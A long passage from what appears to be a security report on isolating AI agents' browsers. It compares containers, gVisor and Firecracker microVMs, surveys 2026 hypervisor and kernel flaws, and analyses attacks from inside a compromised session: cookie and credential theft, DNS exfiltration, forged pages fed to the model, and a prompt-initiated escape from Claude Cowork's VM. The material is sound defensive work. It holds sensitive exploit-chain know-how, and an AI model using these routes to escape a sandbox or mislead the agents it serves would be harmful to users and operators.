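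Deleting a container leaves the host's kernel running, with any changes the attacker made to it, so files altered through Copy Fail could stay in memory and affect later sessions. Destroying a virtual machine also removes its kernel and cached files. Neither kind of deletion can recover data that the attacker has already sent elsewhere.

A microVM can be reused, and its memory then carries over from one task to the next. Lambda uses each one for many successive runs of the same customer's function, for up to 12 hours. Agache and colleagues give the example of a function that adds one to a counter, where the count keeps rising from run to run because the memory survives. Lambda can reuse microVMs because all the runs execute one customer's code. If a browser service did the same across users, a page that took over the browser during one user's task would still control it during the next user's.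 A service that says it runs browsers in microVMs therefore promises less than one that says it runs each session in a new microVM and destroys it afterwards.

### Five ways to run the browser

Google's gVisor is a third option, between containers and virtual machines. It is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel for a container. When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor's main component, the Sentry, handles it with its own version of the Linux function. The Sentry makes far fewer kinds of system call to the host than the container makes to the Sentry.

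The table compares what an attacker needs after taking over a renderer. That first step usually requires two flaws, one in V8 and one to escape the V8 sandbox. The numbers of permitted system calls come from Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

| Arrangement | Further flaws needed to reach the host | Code exposed at each boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Container, browser sandbox off | One, in the host's kernel | The host's kernel, through about 360 system calls under Docker's default profile |
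| Container, browser sandbox on | Two: browser sandbox, host's kernel | Chrome's more privileged processes, then the host's kernel as above |
| gVisor, browser sandbox off | Two: Sentry, host's kernel | The Sentry's version of Linux, then the host's kernel through at most 84 system calls |
| MicroVM, browser sandbox off | Two or three: guest's kernel, then either KVM alone or the VMM and its jail | The guest's whole kernel, then KVM and a few emulated devices, then the host's kernel through at most 55 system calls |
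| MicroVM, browser sandbox on | Three or four: browser sandbox, then as above | Chrome's more privileged processes, then as above |

Kata Containers belongs in the two microVM rows because it runs containers in lightweight virtual machines. It works with ordinary container tools, so an operator who already uses Kubernetes can adopt it without building a new system around Firecracker.

These counts are for a typical attack, and an attacker can sometimes succeed with fewer. Bad Epoll, the kernel flaw that a sandboxed renderer can trigger, lets an attacker skip the browser sandbox. In a container, that flaw alone takes the attacker from the renderer to the host, while in a microVM it gives access only to the guest's kernel, and the attacker still has to get past KVM or the VMM. The operator can also remove a barrier through careless configuration. If Chrome runs as root in the guest with its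 sandbox off, the attacker may be able to take control of the guest's kernel through ordinary administrator features, without exploiting a kernel flaw.

The counts also don't reflect that some flaws are harder to find than others. In the two years to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and 11 in the five isolation programs they studied, including two in Firecracker. Most of the kernel flaws would be useless to someone attacking from a browser, and fewer people look for flaws in Firecracker. Even so, an attacker has probably had many more chances to get past a shared kernel than past a small VMM. For this reason, a container with Chrome's sandbox on protects the host less well than a microVM with the sandbox off, although the count can be two flaws for both.

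Containers and virtual machines also differ in how much an intruder can learn about the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 28 places where a sandbox might reveal such details. The container product revealed details in ten of them, including the exact kernel version, which helps an attacker identify kernel exploits that might work, and the serial numbers of the host's disks, which could show that two sessions were on the same host. gVisor revealed details in two places, and E2B's Firecracker virtual machines revealed none.

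Operators can also give each customer one virtual machine and run containers inside it. Lambda did this before Firecracker, using containers to separate each customer's functions. A kernel flaw could then expose a customer's functions to one another, but not to another customer. In a browser service, this design would protect one company from another, but all the users of a single company's product would share a kernel.

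### The Copy Fail test

Copy Fail, the flaw that let a container change the host's cached copies of files, is a good case to check the table against, because it needed no special privileges and worked reliably.

In the first arrangement, Copy Fail is the one flaw the attacker still needs. In the second, the attacker must first escape Chrome's sandbox, which normally keeps the renderer away from the faulty encryption code. Im lists gVisor, Kata Containers and services that give each pod (Kubernetes' term for a group of containers that run together) its own microVM as effective protection against the attack on other containers. None of them shares the host's cached files with the attacker. Im bases this on how these systems work and does not report trying the attack on them, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov also conclude that Copy Fail affects containers directly, virtual machines only through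 the guest's kernel, and gVisor hardly at all.

Giving each session its own virtual machine still leaves the guest's kernel open to attack. If that kernel is unpatched, an attacker who has escaped the browser sandbox, or whose target browser runs without one, can use Copy Fail to become root in the guest. They can then read every file in the session and send malformed requests to the virtual devices. But the files they alter are in the guest's own memory, so a payments service on the same host and the next browser session both load unaltered files.

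Kernel flaws are also easier to patch with one virtual machine per session. The operator changes the guest kernel that new machines boot, without restarting the host, and the old version disappears as current sessions end. If the service restores snapshots, it also needs a new snapshot. The host still needs the patch, but it is less urgent because a web page can no longer reach the faulty code on the host with just a browser exploit.

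### Why the guest still needs Chrome's sandbox

A malicious page can trigger the same V8 flaw in a browser running inside a virtual machine, and the guest's kernel is ordinary Linux, with the usual bugs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested whether programs in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that attackers have used in past exploits. Programs could reach between 7 and 12 of them in the three microVM products, 11 in the privileged container and 5 in gVisor. In a microVM, these features belong to the guest's kernel, so a successful exploit gives the attacker control of the guest but not the host. The counts don't reflect this difference, so they make microVMs look little better than containers.

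Agache and colleagues write that every component around a Lambda microVM treats the code inside it as untrusted. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* describes customers' workloads as both "sacred" and "malicious", meaning that the host has to protect them while also protecting itself from them.

For the user, a compromised guest may already be the worst outcome, because the guest contains the session's logins and files. Of the barriers in the table, only Chrome's own sandbox protects the rest of the session from a hostile page. If the sandbox holds, an attacker who takes over the renderer for one site cannot directly read another site's cookies or open a downloaded file.

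A microVM also removes the conflict between Chrome's sandbox and the container's restrictions. The extra kernel code that Chrome's user namespaces expose is in the guest's kernel, which serves only one session and which the operator already expects to be compromised. The operator can therefore give Chrome every kernel feature it needs without exposing other tenants to the added risk. Agache and colleagues say more generally that a guest's kernel can offer all its features "with no change to the threat model".

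Chrome's sandbox still has to be turned on, because Playwright starts Chromium without it unless the developer asks for it. Many operators also keep their existing container image and run it inside the virtual machine. If that container uses Docker's default profile, the profile still blocks Chrome's namespaces, but operators can now safely relax it. Chrome must run under an ordinary account, and the guest kernel must support user namespaces and seccomp. This support is worth checking because microVM kernels often leave features out. On a hosted service, the customer may not control any of these settings, and the provider may withhold the permissions Chrome needs even if it runs the customer's container inside a virtual machine.

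Chrome's sandbox is still useful inside a virtual machine. If an operator kept `--no-sandbox` for convenience, thinking the virtual machine was enough, the operator's servers would be protected but each user's session would be open to the two-flaw exploits that have become cheap. Once the virtual machine is in place, turning the browser sandbox on has almost no downside.

### The case for gVisor

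*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) makes two common criticisms of gVisor: it isolates less strongly than full virtualisation because it still relies on the host's operating system, and it supports fewer programs because it lacks some system calls. The second criticism matters less for browsers than it once did.

In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration from the gVisor project, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three AI agents and all their supporting services in gVisor. One agent used the standard Linux version of Google Chrome in headless mode to open a website and take a screenshot. Another had Camofox, a browser based on Firefox. Perot and Chen also ran Docker inside gVisor. gVisor still lacks a few Linux features, including io_uring, a fast way to read and write files, but Chrome evidently works without them. Perot and Chen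 had to work around one difference in how containers find each other by name.

Their example starts Chrome with its sandbox off, as in the table. They do not explain why, and gVisor may not require this. Docker runs inside gVisor and depends on namespaces and seccomp filters, so the Sentry must provide versions of both. An operator should test whether Chrome's sandbox starts there before disabling it, because the user's session needs that protection in gVisor as much as in a virtual machine.

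gVisor's security record is good. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published flaw from the two years to May 2026 that would let an attacker escape it, while Firecracker had two that might help an attacker cross to the host and runc had four. Google also tests gVisor continuously with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs, and publishes the results. They found no public fuzzing of Firecracker, though AWS probably does some privately. When they rated the five products on resistance to escape, gVisor was the only one to pass without reservations.

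That rating deserves some weight, but it does not settle the choice for a shared browser service. Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered a single company running untrusted code on its own servers, and excluded attacks by one tenant on another. A few years of published flaws is also a small sample. gVisor's isolation depends on the Sentry correctly reproducing a large part of Linux, in a process that the attacker's program talks to constantly. If the attacker takes over the Sentry, the next barrier is the host's kernel, behind a filter. In a microVM, the processor enforces the separation of memory, and the attacker has a few simple devices to attack. Someone who gives this structural difference more weight than the short record will prefer the microVM for strangers' sessions, but gVisor is a reasonable choice for those who trust the record or the testing behind it.

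Google often releases a fix for a gVisor vulnerability months before disclosing it. In the cases that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined, the gap was 165 to 458 days. An operator who waits for a security announcement instead of installing every release may therefore spend a year running code whose flaw is visible in the public source.

There is little hard evidence on Chrome's speed in gVisor, and none of the following figures comes from Chrome. Browserbase puts gVisor's overhead on frequent system calls at 10% to 30%, and a microVM's slowdown of a whole workload at 2% to 8%. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in a healthcare company, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading a file from start to end 20% to 40% slower. JavaScript calculations make few system calls, so they should run at close to normal speed. Pages that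 open many connections or use many processes will probably slow down more. For an agent, the delay may hardly matter, because each step also waits for the language model, which took 0.5 to 3 seconds in the healthcare deployment.

gVisor's biggest practical advantage is that it does not need KVM. Firecracker does, so it can run only on physical servers or on cloud machines that let customers start virtual machines inside them. Lambda uses physical servers for this reason. A team that rents ordinary cloud machines may be able to install gVisor the same day, and it would have stopped Copy Fail from reaching other sessions.

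### Earlier browsers in virtual machines

People ran browsers in virtual machines long before AI agents began using browsers. In 2005, Microsoft researchers built HoneyMonkey to find websites that attacked their visitors. Its programs opened suspicious pages in Internet Explorer inside Windows virtual machines without clicking anything, so if a new program appeared outside the browser's own folders, the page must have exploited the browser. The researchers first opened pages on machines without security updates, then tested the pages that attacked those machines on better-patched ones. If a page could still take over a fully patched machine, it was using an exploit that had no fix. HoneyMonkey found its first such exploit within months.

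Bromium, founded in 2010, brought the idea to office computers. Its software opened each untrusted web page or document in a small virtual machine on the employee's PC, and discarded the machine when the employee closed the page or document. HP bought Bromium in 2019 and continued the product as Sure Click. Microsoft added a similar feature, Application Guard, to Windows 10 and its Edge browser in 2017. Sites that a company had not marked as trusted opened in a separate, hardware-isolated copy of the browser. Microsoft deprecated Application Guard for Edge in December 2023 and dropped it from Windows 11 the following year.

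Its retirement is only weak evidence against the same design for agents. On a desktop, an isolated browser interferes with features people expect, such as extensions, saved passwords, and copying text or files between windows. An agent's session usually starts empty, and a program handles whatever goes in or out. Agent operators could also borrow from HoneyMonkey by checking the guest for unexpected programs before destroying it, which may catch an exploit whose traces would otherwise be deleted with the machine.

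## How the virtual machine boundary can fail

Between January and August 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in Firecracker, at least four in KVM, and an escape from a desktop agent's virtual machine that exploited neither the VMM nor KVM. Guests can also leak data from the host through processor side channels. Most of these attacks start with root access in the guest, which taking over a renderer alone does not give an attacker.

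### Device code in the VMM

The guest sends the VMM the settings for the shared-memory queues that carry requests to its virtual devices. Firecracker's guests normally do this through a simple interface called MMIO. Version 1.13.0 added the option to use PCI, the usual interface in physical computers, which moves data faster. A flaw in the PCI code, CVE-2026-5747, let a guest change a queue's settings after the device had started, which could cause Firecracker to write outside the memory it was meant to use.

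According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker with root in the guest can use this flaw to crash the Firecracker process, which ends that session. AWS says running code on the host requires additional conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot configurations. Browser services normally choose the guest kernel themselves, so the kernel condition is more likely to be met on services where customers supply their own. The snapshot condition deserves more attention from browser operators, because many restore sessions from snapshots and AWS does not specify which configurations it means.

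OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10. PCI is off by default, so many installations were never exposed. AWS said the flaw affected none of its own services. Firecracker versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it. In late May, almost seven weeks after the notice, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that E2B's self-hosted software still used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default, which is vulnerable when PCI is on. They could not tell which version E2B ran in its own cloud.

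AWS credits Anthropic with reporting the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on April 7, the same day as AWS's notice, describes a similar bug that Anthropic's model found in a VMM used in production. The paper does not name the VMM because the bug had no fix yet, so it may or may not be Firecracker. The VMM was written in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents out-of-bounds writes. But a VMM has to handle raw memory addresses to exchange data with a guest. Languages such as Rust allow this by letting programmers exempt sections of code from the usual checks, and the bug was in one of those sections.

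Mythos Preview failed to turn the bug into a working escape. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could easily use it to crash the host process and could conceivably use it in a longer exploit chain. Models have become much better at writing exploits since April, so an operator should not assume that a current model would also fail.

QEMU has more devices than Firecracker, which gives an attacker more places to look for bugs. In *From virtio-snd 0-day to hypervisor escape*, Mišetić describes how a team looked for devices that had received little scrutiny and picked the virtual sound card. It contained three memory bugs, all more than two years old, which QEMU's developers happened to fix the same week the team found them. To make the escape reliable, the team also turned on a device that shares a host folder with the guest. Firecracker has neither device, and a browser doesn't need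 them to take screenshots or fill in forms.

An attacker who takes over Firecracker's process is still confined to the jail and restricted by the process's system call filter. Other microVM products can be less strict. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested microsandbox, which uses a different virtual machine monitor, none of its 16 threads had a system call filter.

### The jailer

CVE-2026-1386, which AWS disclosed in January, is a flaw in the jailer. If someone had placed a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) in a virtual machine's jail folder, the jailer could follow it and overwrite a file elsewhere on the host.

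An attacker needs access to the host and to the jailer's folder to place the link. Even root in the guest is not enough, because the guest can access only the virtual disk that Firecracker presents to it. AWS says its services already restricted access to the host and the folder, and it advises anyone who cannot update to version 1.13.2 or 1.14.1 to do the same.

The flaw would be more useful to an attacker who had already taken over another program on the host. A browser service runs several programs on the host that handle session data, such as the one that receives downloads. If that program can also write to the jail folders, an attacker who exploits it with a malformed file might use the jailer to turn limited access into control of the host. Giving each host program access to only the folders it needs prevents this, even if the jailer has a flaw.

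### KVM

An exploit for KVM bypasses the jail, but public examples used to be rare. Wilhelm (2021), a Project Zero researcher, described an escape that he believed was the first published one to break KVM without relying on a bug in a program such as QEMU. It worked only on AMD processors, and the flaw had been in Linux for just a few releases.

The four KVM flaws disclosed in 2026 were mostly older and reached more machines.

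| Disclosed | Flaw | Processors | In Linux since | Needs nested virtualisation | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Amazon researchers' find | Intel and AMD | 2021 | Yes, in normal setups | Host crash and corrupted kernel memory |
| June | ITScape | ARM | 2024 | No | Commands on the host as root |
| July | Januscape | Intel and AMD | About 2010 | Yes | Escape to the host |
| August | Zapscape | AMD, and Intel in some setups | 2020 | Yes | Commands on the host as root |

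Nested virtualisation lets a guest run its own virtual machines. A program in an inner machine needs three address conversions, through the tables of its own kernel, the outer guest and the host, but the processor can do only two. KVM therefore merges two of the sets of tables into one, called shadow page tables. The outer guest can change its tables at any time, so KVM must keep updating the merged copy and its records of which entries point to which pages. All three flaws on Intel and AMD are mistakes in this bookkeeping that leave the host's kernel using memory it has already freed.

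A browser session doesn't need to run virtual machines, so an operator can turn off nested virtualisation for sessions to prevent a page from exploiting any of the three flaws. According to Roy (2026), in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*, the March flaw can also affect hosts that have disabled the processor's second-level address translation, which few would do. Operators should check the nested virtualisation setting themselves, because in arrakis, one of the microVM products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, programs in the guest could use KVM by default.

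Running microVMs on rented cloud machines requires nested virtualisation, because the rented machine is already a guest and each browser session runs in another virtual machine inside it. An attacker in a session cannot use Januscape or Zapscape directly, since both require control of the rented machine's kernel. But an attacker who escaped the session through another flaw would have that control, and could then threaten the cloud provider's host and its other customers.

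ITScape is different because an ordinary guest can reach the faulty code. That code emulates part of the interrupt controller, the component that signals the processor when a device needs attention. Kim (2026) calls ITScape the first publicly known escape from KVM on ARM. Kim released a demonstration and says that an exploit for real servers exists, but has not published that exploit.

Whether an ARM guest on Firecracker could reach this code depended on the version. Nanos (2026), in *When the bug is real but the path isn't*, found no trace of the interrupt device in 1.12.1 or earlier. From 1.13.0, Firecracker gave it to every ARM guest because PCI support required it. The developers did not list the change in the release notes, so an operator who chose Firecracker for its short list of devices would have had to read the code to learn of the addition. PCI support therefore both introduced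 CVE-2026-5747 and exposed a flaw in the host's kernel. Turning PCI off protected against the CVE but not the kernel flaw, because the interrupt device stayed. The other full VMMs that Nanos tested, including QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, exposed the device as well.

Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, a KVM escape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). That is more than its rewards for GhostLock and all of Calif's Chrome flaws combined. The Januscape flaw had been in Linux for about 16 years, and Kim (2026) reports in *Januscape* that it worked as a zero-day in kvmCTF, Google's reward programme for KVM exploits. The code Kim released only crashes the host, and UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* from July mentions no known attacks.

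Once a flaw is public, an attacker may need far less money and skill. Zapscape came with a complete exploit for an emulated AMD server. Kim writes in *Zapscape* that an attacker would have to adapt it to the target's kernel, which is "not a difficult task". Kim expects more KVM flaws to appear and recommends a lasting routine for patching hosts. Browser services are well suited to this because their sessions are short. With a limit of eight hours, as on AWS's service, an operator can stop sending new sessions to a host, wait for the old ones to finish and restart the host with a new kernel on the same day.

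A KVM flaw may also help an attacker confined to Firecracker's jail, because the jail must let Firecracker use KVM. Kim notes that exploiting Zapscape is easier and more stable for someone who can send KVM commands from the host. This route is unproven, since Kim is describing an ordinary user on the host, and Firecracker's filter would block some of those commands.

### Leaks through the processor

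A processor saves time by predicting which way a program will branch and starting on the next instructions before the branch is decided. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in its caches. Spectre attacks exploit these traces and don't need an ordinary bug in the VMM or KVM. They train the processor to predict wrongly in someone else's program, so that it briefly handles secret data, and then recover the data by timing memory accesses.

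Andronchik and Lokhmakov left these attacks out of their comparison of sandboxes but cited earlier work on them. In 2023, Weissman and colleagues tested Firecracker against several of them and concluded that it added little protection of its own, so the operator has to rely on processor updates and the host kernel's settings.

Newer research has made attacks on the host more realistic. Kaspersky points out that some earlier work on virtual machines assumed the attacker already had malware on the host, which would leave little to steal. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) describes an attack that needs only control of a guest. It exploits processors that do not fully separate predictions based on a guest's activity from those used for host programs, and it can read memory from an unmodified QEMU process. The abstract, reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering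 (2025), lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake among the affected processors and gives a leak rate of 32 bytes a second on Zen 4.

At that rate, an attacker could read about 29 kilobytes in a 15-minute session, AWS's default, and less than a megabyte in eight hours. That is too little to copy a database but enough to steal a password or key. Graf and colleagues extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. A key is only a few dozen bytes long, so they presumably spent most of that time finding it.

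Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) describes the target as user-space hypervisor software "such as QEMU". Firecracker also runs in user space, so the same kind of attack could work against it, but the demonstration used QEMU. A successful attack on Firecracker would also probably expose less if each session has its own Firecracker process and the operator keeps no keys in it, because the process would mostly hold the memory of the guest the attacker already controls.

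To protect against VMScape, the host clears the processor's branch predictions each time control passes from a guest back to the VMM. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%, which is worth accepting for a browser service whose customers do not trust one another. A session that uses its virtual devices heavily will probably slow down more, because it hands control to the VMM more often.

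Other leaks reveal what a neighbouring workload is running but not its data. Processors change speed with their workload, and a program that measures those changes can sometimes identify what else is running. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) found Firecracker 1.1.0 vulnerable to this even with a container inside the microVM. For most users of a browser agent, this leak is much less harmful than a stolen login.

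### Folders shared with the host

An operator can also open the boundary on purpose. Anthropic explains that the main loop of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, runs directly on the user's computer, while shell commands and code that Claude writes run in a Linux virtual machine. On a Mac, Apple's virtualisation software keeps the two apart.

On July 23, 2026, Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, a way for code in Claude Cowork's local virtual machine to reach the user's files. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the machine had the Mac's file system attached as a shared folder with write access. Only root in the guest was supposed to be able to use that folder. The company's researchers started the attack with one short message to the agent and became root through a known type of flaw in the guest's Linux kernel. They could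 then reach anything the logged-in user could, including credentials. About 500,000 Mac users were exposed before the problem was addressed.

Apple's virtualisation software worked correctly throughout. It shared a folder with the guest, as configured, and only the guest's kernel controlled who could open it. That control is weak because a virtual machine is meant to contain attacks that have already compromised the guest's kernel. The host therefore has to enforce any limit on what a session may read.

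Cowork runs on personal computers, but operators of server-side browser services can make the same mistake. They might share one folder of uploads with every session and rely on file permissions in the guest to keep users apart, or share a writable browser cache so that pages load faster. An attacker with root in one guest could then read other users' uploads or plant files for later sessions. Copying each session's files onto its own small disk is safer. Firecracker doesn't support shared folders, which encourages this design, but a file service over the network or vsock that gives any session any file it requests would undo the benefit.

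### What a browser attacker has to add

In the table, the attacker has already taken over a renderer in a guest with Chrome's sandbox on. "Guest root" includes control of the guest's kernel, which these exploits need in practice.

| Weak point | What the attacker still needs | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's PCI code | Browser sandbox escape, guest root, PCI turned on, and AWS's further conditions | Firecracker's process, still in its jail |
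| The jailer | Access to the jailer's folder on the host | The ability to overwrite files on the host |
| KVM on Intel or AMD | Browser sandbox escape, guest root, nested virtualisation available to the session | The host and every session on it |
| KVM on ARM | Browser sandbox escape, guest root, a VMM that exposes the faulty device | The host and every session on it |
| The processor | Control of the guest, a host without the mitigation, and time | Small amounts of the VMM's memory |
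| A shared folder | Browser sandbox escape, and usually guest root | Whatever the host has shared |

Most rows include guest root, which in 2026 was the easiest missing piece for an attacker to get. In notes on both ITScape and Zapscape, Kim suggests that an attacker without guest root first use a flaw such as Dirty Frag to get it. Public exploits for such flaws work on any guest whose kernel the operator has not updated.

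The operator decides much of this when building the guest image. A current kernel removes the published flaws, and one with less code also removes some that nobody has found yet. For example, AWS (2026) notes that Amazon Linux does not ship the module containing Fragnesia, a relative of Copy Fail. Leaving out support for loadable modules would also help. Kim says an attacker on a real cloud would run Zapscape's steps from a module in the guest's kernel, so without that support the attacker would need a flaw that gives control of the kernel itself, not just root.

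Reaching the host of a fully updated system from a web page takes a long chain of exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to get from a web page past both the renderer's and the operating system's sandboxes. An attacker would then need a flaw in the guest's kernel and one in KVM, six in all, and each exploit would have to work without crashing the session. Mythos Preview also wrote exploits that gave ordinary Linux users root, but it failed to escape the virtual machine in the one case Carlini and colleagues describe. Few attackers would use six zero-days on a browser session, and those who could would more likely target the host's other tenants than the page's visitor.

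Kim observes that people who rent a cloud machine usually have root on it already. Similarly, if a browser service lets customers run their own programs in the guest, as general-purpose agent sandboxes do, an attacker can skip most of the chain by opening an account. The attacker then needs no browser exploit, and a single KVM flaw on an unpatched host is enough to reach every other tenant. If the service gives customers only a browser to control and keeps their code outside the guest, a malicious customer must still exploit the renderer first.

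## What an attacker can still do inside an isolated session

An attacker with root in one session's virtual machine can harm the user without escaping from it. They can use the accounts the browser is logged in to, read the task's files and any keys in the machine, send data over the network, and change the page content that goes back to the model. They can also turn off any control that runs in the machine or feed it false data, so the controls that limit them have to run outside it.

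### Logged-in accounts and files

An attacker with root in the guest can copy the login cookies of every site in the session, and many sites will accept a copied cookie from another computer. If a site rejects it, the attacker can still act through the browser in the guest. Deleting the virtual machine ends access through that browser, but a copied cookie works until it expires or the login session is revoked. An operator who suspects an exploit therefore also has to get the user's sessions on those sites revoked.

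Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* describes barriers around a hostile renderer, and this attacker is already past them. The operator can still control how much the guest contains.

A fresh session with an empty profile for each task keeps one task's logins away from the next task's pages. Within a task, the browser needs only the logins that the task uses, and some tasks can be split. If an agent has to compare prices at unfamiliar shops and then order from a regular supplier, one session with no logins can do the comparison, and a second one, which opens only the supplier's site, can place the order. An attacker who exploits the browser through one of the shops' pages then has no login cookies to steal. The operator can also limit the files in a session by copying in the one spreadsheet the task needs instead of the user's whole folder.

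### Keys and cloud credentials

A virtual machine does not protect keys stored inside it, such as those Jaiswal took from PostHog. Browser Use, which runs millions of agents, removed such keys from its machines. Cundric (2026) explains in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* that the company first ran its agents on its own servers and isolated only the tool that ran their code. It later moved each whole agent into a microVM that receives only three values: a session token, a session ID and the address of a "control plane", a service outside the machine that holds the real keys.

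The agent sends its language model requests to the control plane with the token. The control plane checks that the session is still active, adds the model provider's key and forwards the request. For files, it issues temporary links that work only for that session. An attacker who steals the token could run up model charges, up to a cap, and read the session's files, but would not get the provider's key or a database password. Cundric's rule is that an agent should have "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving". A browser logged in to the user's email cannot fully meet that rule, because the login is worth stealing.

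Cloud credentials can also reach a guest without appearing in its environment variables. If a customer attaches a role to an AWS browser, the microVM's own metadata service supplies temporary credentials for that role. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, any code in the machine can read them. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, which covers AWS's similar service for running code, points out that an attacker who extracts such credentials can use them elsewhere, outside the sandbox's network limits. Their short lifetime helps against a slow attacker, but a script can use them within seconds.

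Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team found that this metadata service answered requests that had no session token. Requiring a token helps against an attacker who can only make the browser fetch an address, as in Li and Wang's screenshot case. Since February 14, 2026, newly deployed agents have used only the version that requires a token, but AWS left both versions available by default in its browser tool. Neither version stops an attacker running native code in the guest, because they can request a token themselves.

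BeyondTrust recommends creating the browser without a role unless the task needs one, which leaves the metadata service with no credentials to give out. If the task needs a role, it should have as few permissions as possible. The customer may never find out that credentials were stolen, because AWS's logs for these browsers record only session usage, not what happens inside the session.

### Routes out of the guest

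An attacker can usually send stolen data out of the guest over the browser session's open internet connection. The rules that block internal addresses have to run outside the guest, because an attacker with root can delete any firewall rule inside it.

An outbound proxy passes on the session's traffic and can inspect or refuse it. AWS's *Customize AI agent browsing with proxies, profiles, and extensions* describes an option to send a browser's traffic through the customer's own proxy. An uncompromised browser follows this setting, but an attacker's program can ignore it and connect directly. The surrounding network therefore has to refuse every connection that does not go through the proxy.

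Operators easily overlook DNS, the system that turns a website's name into a network address. Unit 42 tested a mode of AWS's code service that AWS had described as offering "complete isolation with no external access". Programs in it could not open ordinary connections, but they could look up any name on the internet. An attacker who owns a domain can put stolen data into the names that the guest looks up, and the domain's server receives them and can send instructions back in its replies. AWS has since corrected the description and recommends a private network with a DNS firewall for customers who need full isolation. In a later test, haitmg.pl found that AWS had tightened the original mode considerably, but that private networks without the DNS firewall still leaked.

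Closing DNS achieves little if the browser may open any website, because the attacker can upload the data to a website instead. It matters once the operator restricts the session to a few sites. Browser Use's newer design is somewhere in between. Cundric's *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* describes the control plane as the agent's only way to the outside, but the network rules also permit public HTTPS, the encrypted protocol of ordinary websites. The microVM's own AWS role allows little more than writing logs, so an attacker would find few company secrets to send, but could send the user's files almost anywhere.

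### False pages for the model

The model usually runs outside the virtual machine, often on another company's servers, and receives web pages only as snapshots and screenshots from the browser in the guest. An attacker who controls the guest can forge both to show the model any page under any address, including a page the browser never opened. They can also report that a click worked when the browser did something else.

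Suppose a company asks an agent to look up a supplier's bank details on the supplier's website and then pay an invoice through a separate payment tool. Earlier in the task, the agent opened a page that took over its browser. The browser now returns the supplier's real page with the account number replaced by the attacker's. The model reads that number and, following its instructions, uses the payment tool to send the money there. The attacker has not left the virtual machine, and the guest's network rules don't block the payment because the payment tool runs outside the virtual machine with its own permissions.

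A compromised browser gives an attacker more than ordinary prompt injection does, because it can change what the model reads from other sites, such as the user's bank or employer. The malicious pages in *Mind the Web* (2025) could change only their own content, yet their text got one agent to leak a system file, another to post a false confession of theft on the user's Twitter account, and a third to summarise the wrong subject.

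The attacker also does not need to give the model any commands. Models have become better at ignoring planted commands. When *ceLLMate* reran the fixed attacks from the WASP benchmark, fewer than 17% succeeded against any model tested. But because a false account number is not a command, a model that ignored every planted command would still send money to that account.

*Beware EviLLM* (2026) considers a similar attacker, who has taken over the browser of a programmer using a chatbot. The attacker can change the programmer's request before it reaches the model, or change the code the model returns before the programmer sees it. The main practical difficulty is avoiding a suspicious delay, but with a browser agent there may be nobody watching to notice one.

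Many defences against prompt injection fail once an attacker controls the browser, because they trust what it reports. Iqbal notes that a screenshot or a flat text snapshot doesn't show which website each piece of content came from, so the model cannot separate a shop's text from an advertiser's. Labelling the content by source fixes this only if the browser supplies correct labels. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) treats everything the model writes as untrusted, and shows the user the real destination and contents of a form before the agent submits it. But the browser supplies both those details and the card itself, so an attacker who controls it can falsify them.

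Iqbal argues that oversight has to sit outside the model, in code whose rules page content cannot change. If the browser may be compromised, that code also has to run where the browser cannot modify it. The harness can treat everything from the browser as untrusted, whichever site it seems to come from. The agent's other tools can enforce their own limits. For example, a payment tool might allow payments only to accounts the user has already saved. To check an important fact, the operator can reopen the page in a new virtual machine that has visited nothing else, or query the site's API directly, and treat any difference between the answers as a sign that something is wrong.

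OpenAI describes a check for cases where someone has already misled the model. It looks for attempts to send information from the conversation to a third party, including through searches and page visits, and either prompts the user or blocks the transfer. Such a check still works on tools that run outside the guest, but it cannot detect data that the compromised browser sends on its own.

False content can also outlast the session. If the harness saves what the agent read to long-term memory, deleting the virtual machine leaves the false entry in place. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* found that the preconditions for poisoning an agent's chat memory exist in current products.

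### Keeping secrets out of the guest: Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box*, which runs every agent job in its own Firecracker microVM, assumes that everything in the guest is hostile. The guest has no network card, so no DNS query can leave it, and all of its web traffic goes over vsock to a proxy on the host.

For each connection, the proxy looks up the site's address itself. It refuses internal addresses, the host's own addresses and cloud metadata services, even if the operator's list of permitted sites would allow them. It then connects to the exact address it checked, so an attacker cannot pass the check with a name that points to a harmless address and then switch it to an internal one. If a site is not on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.

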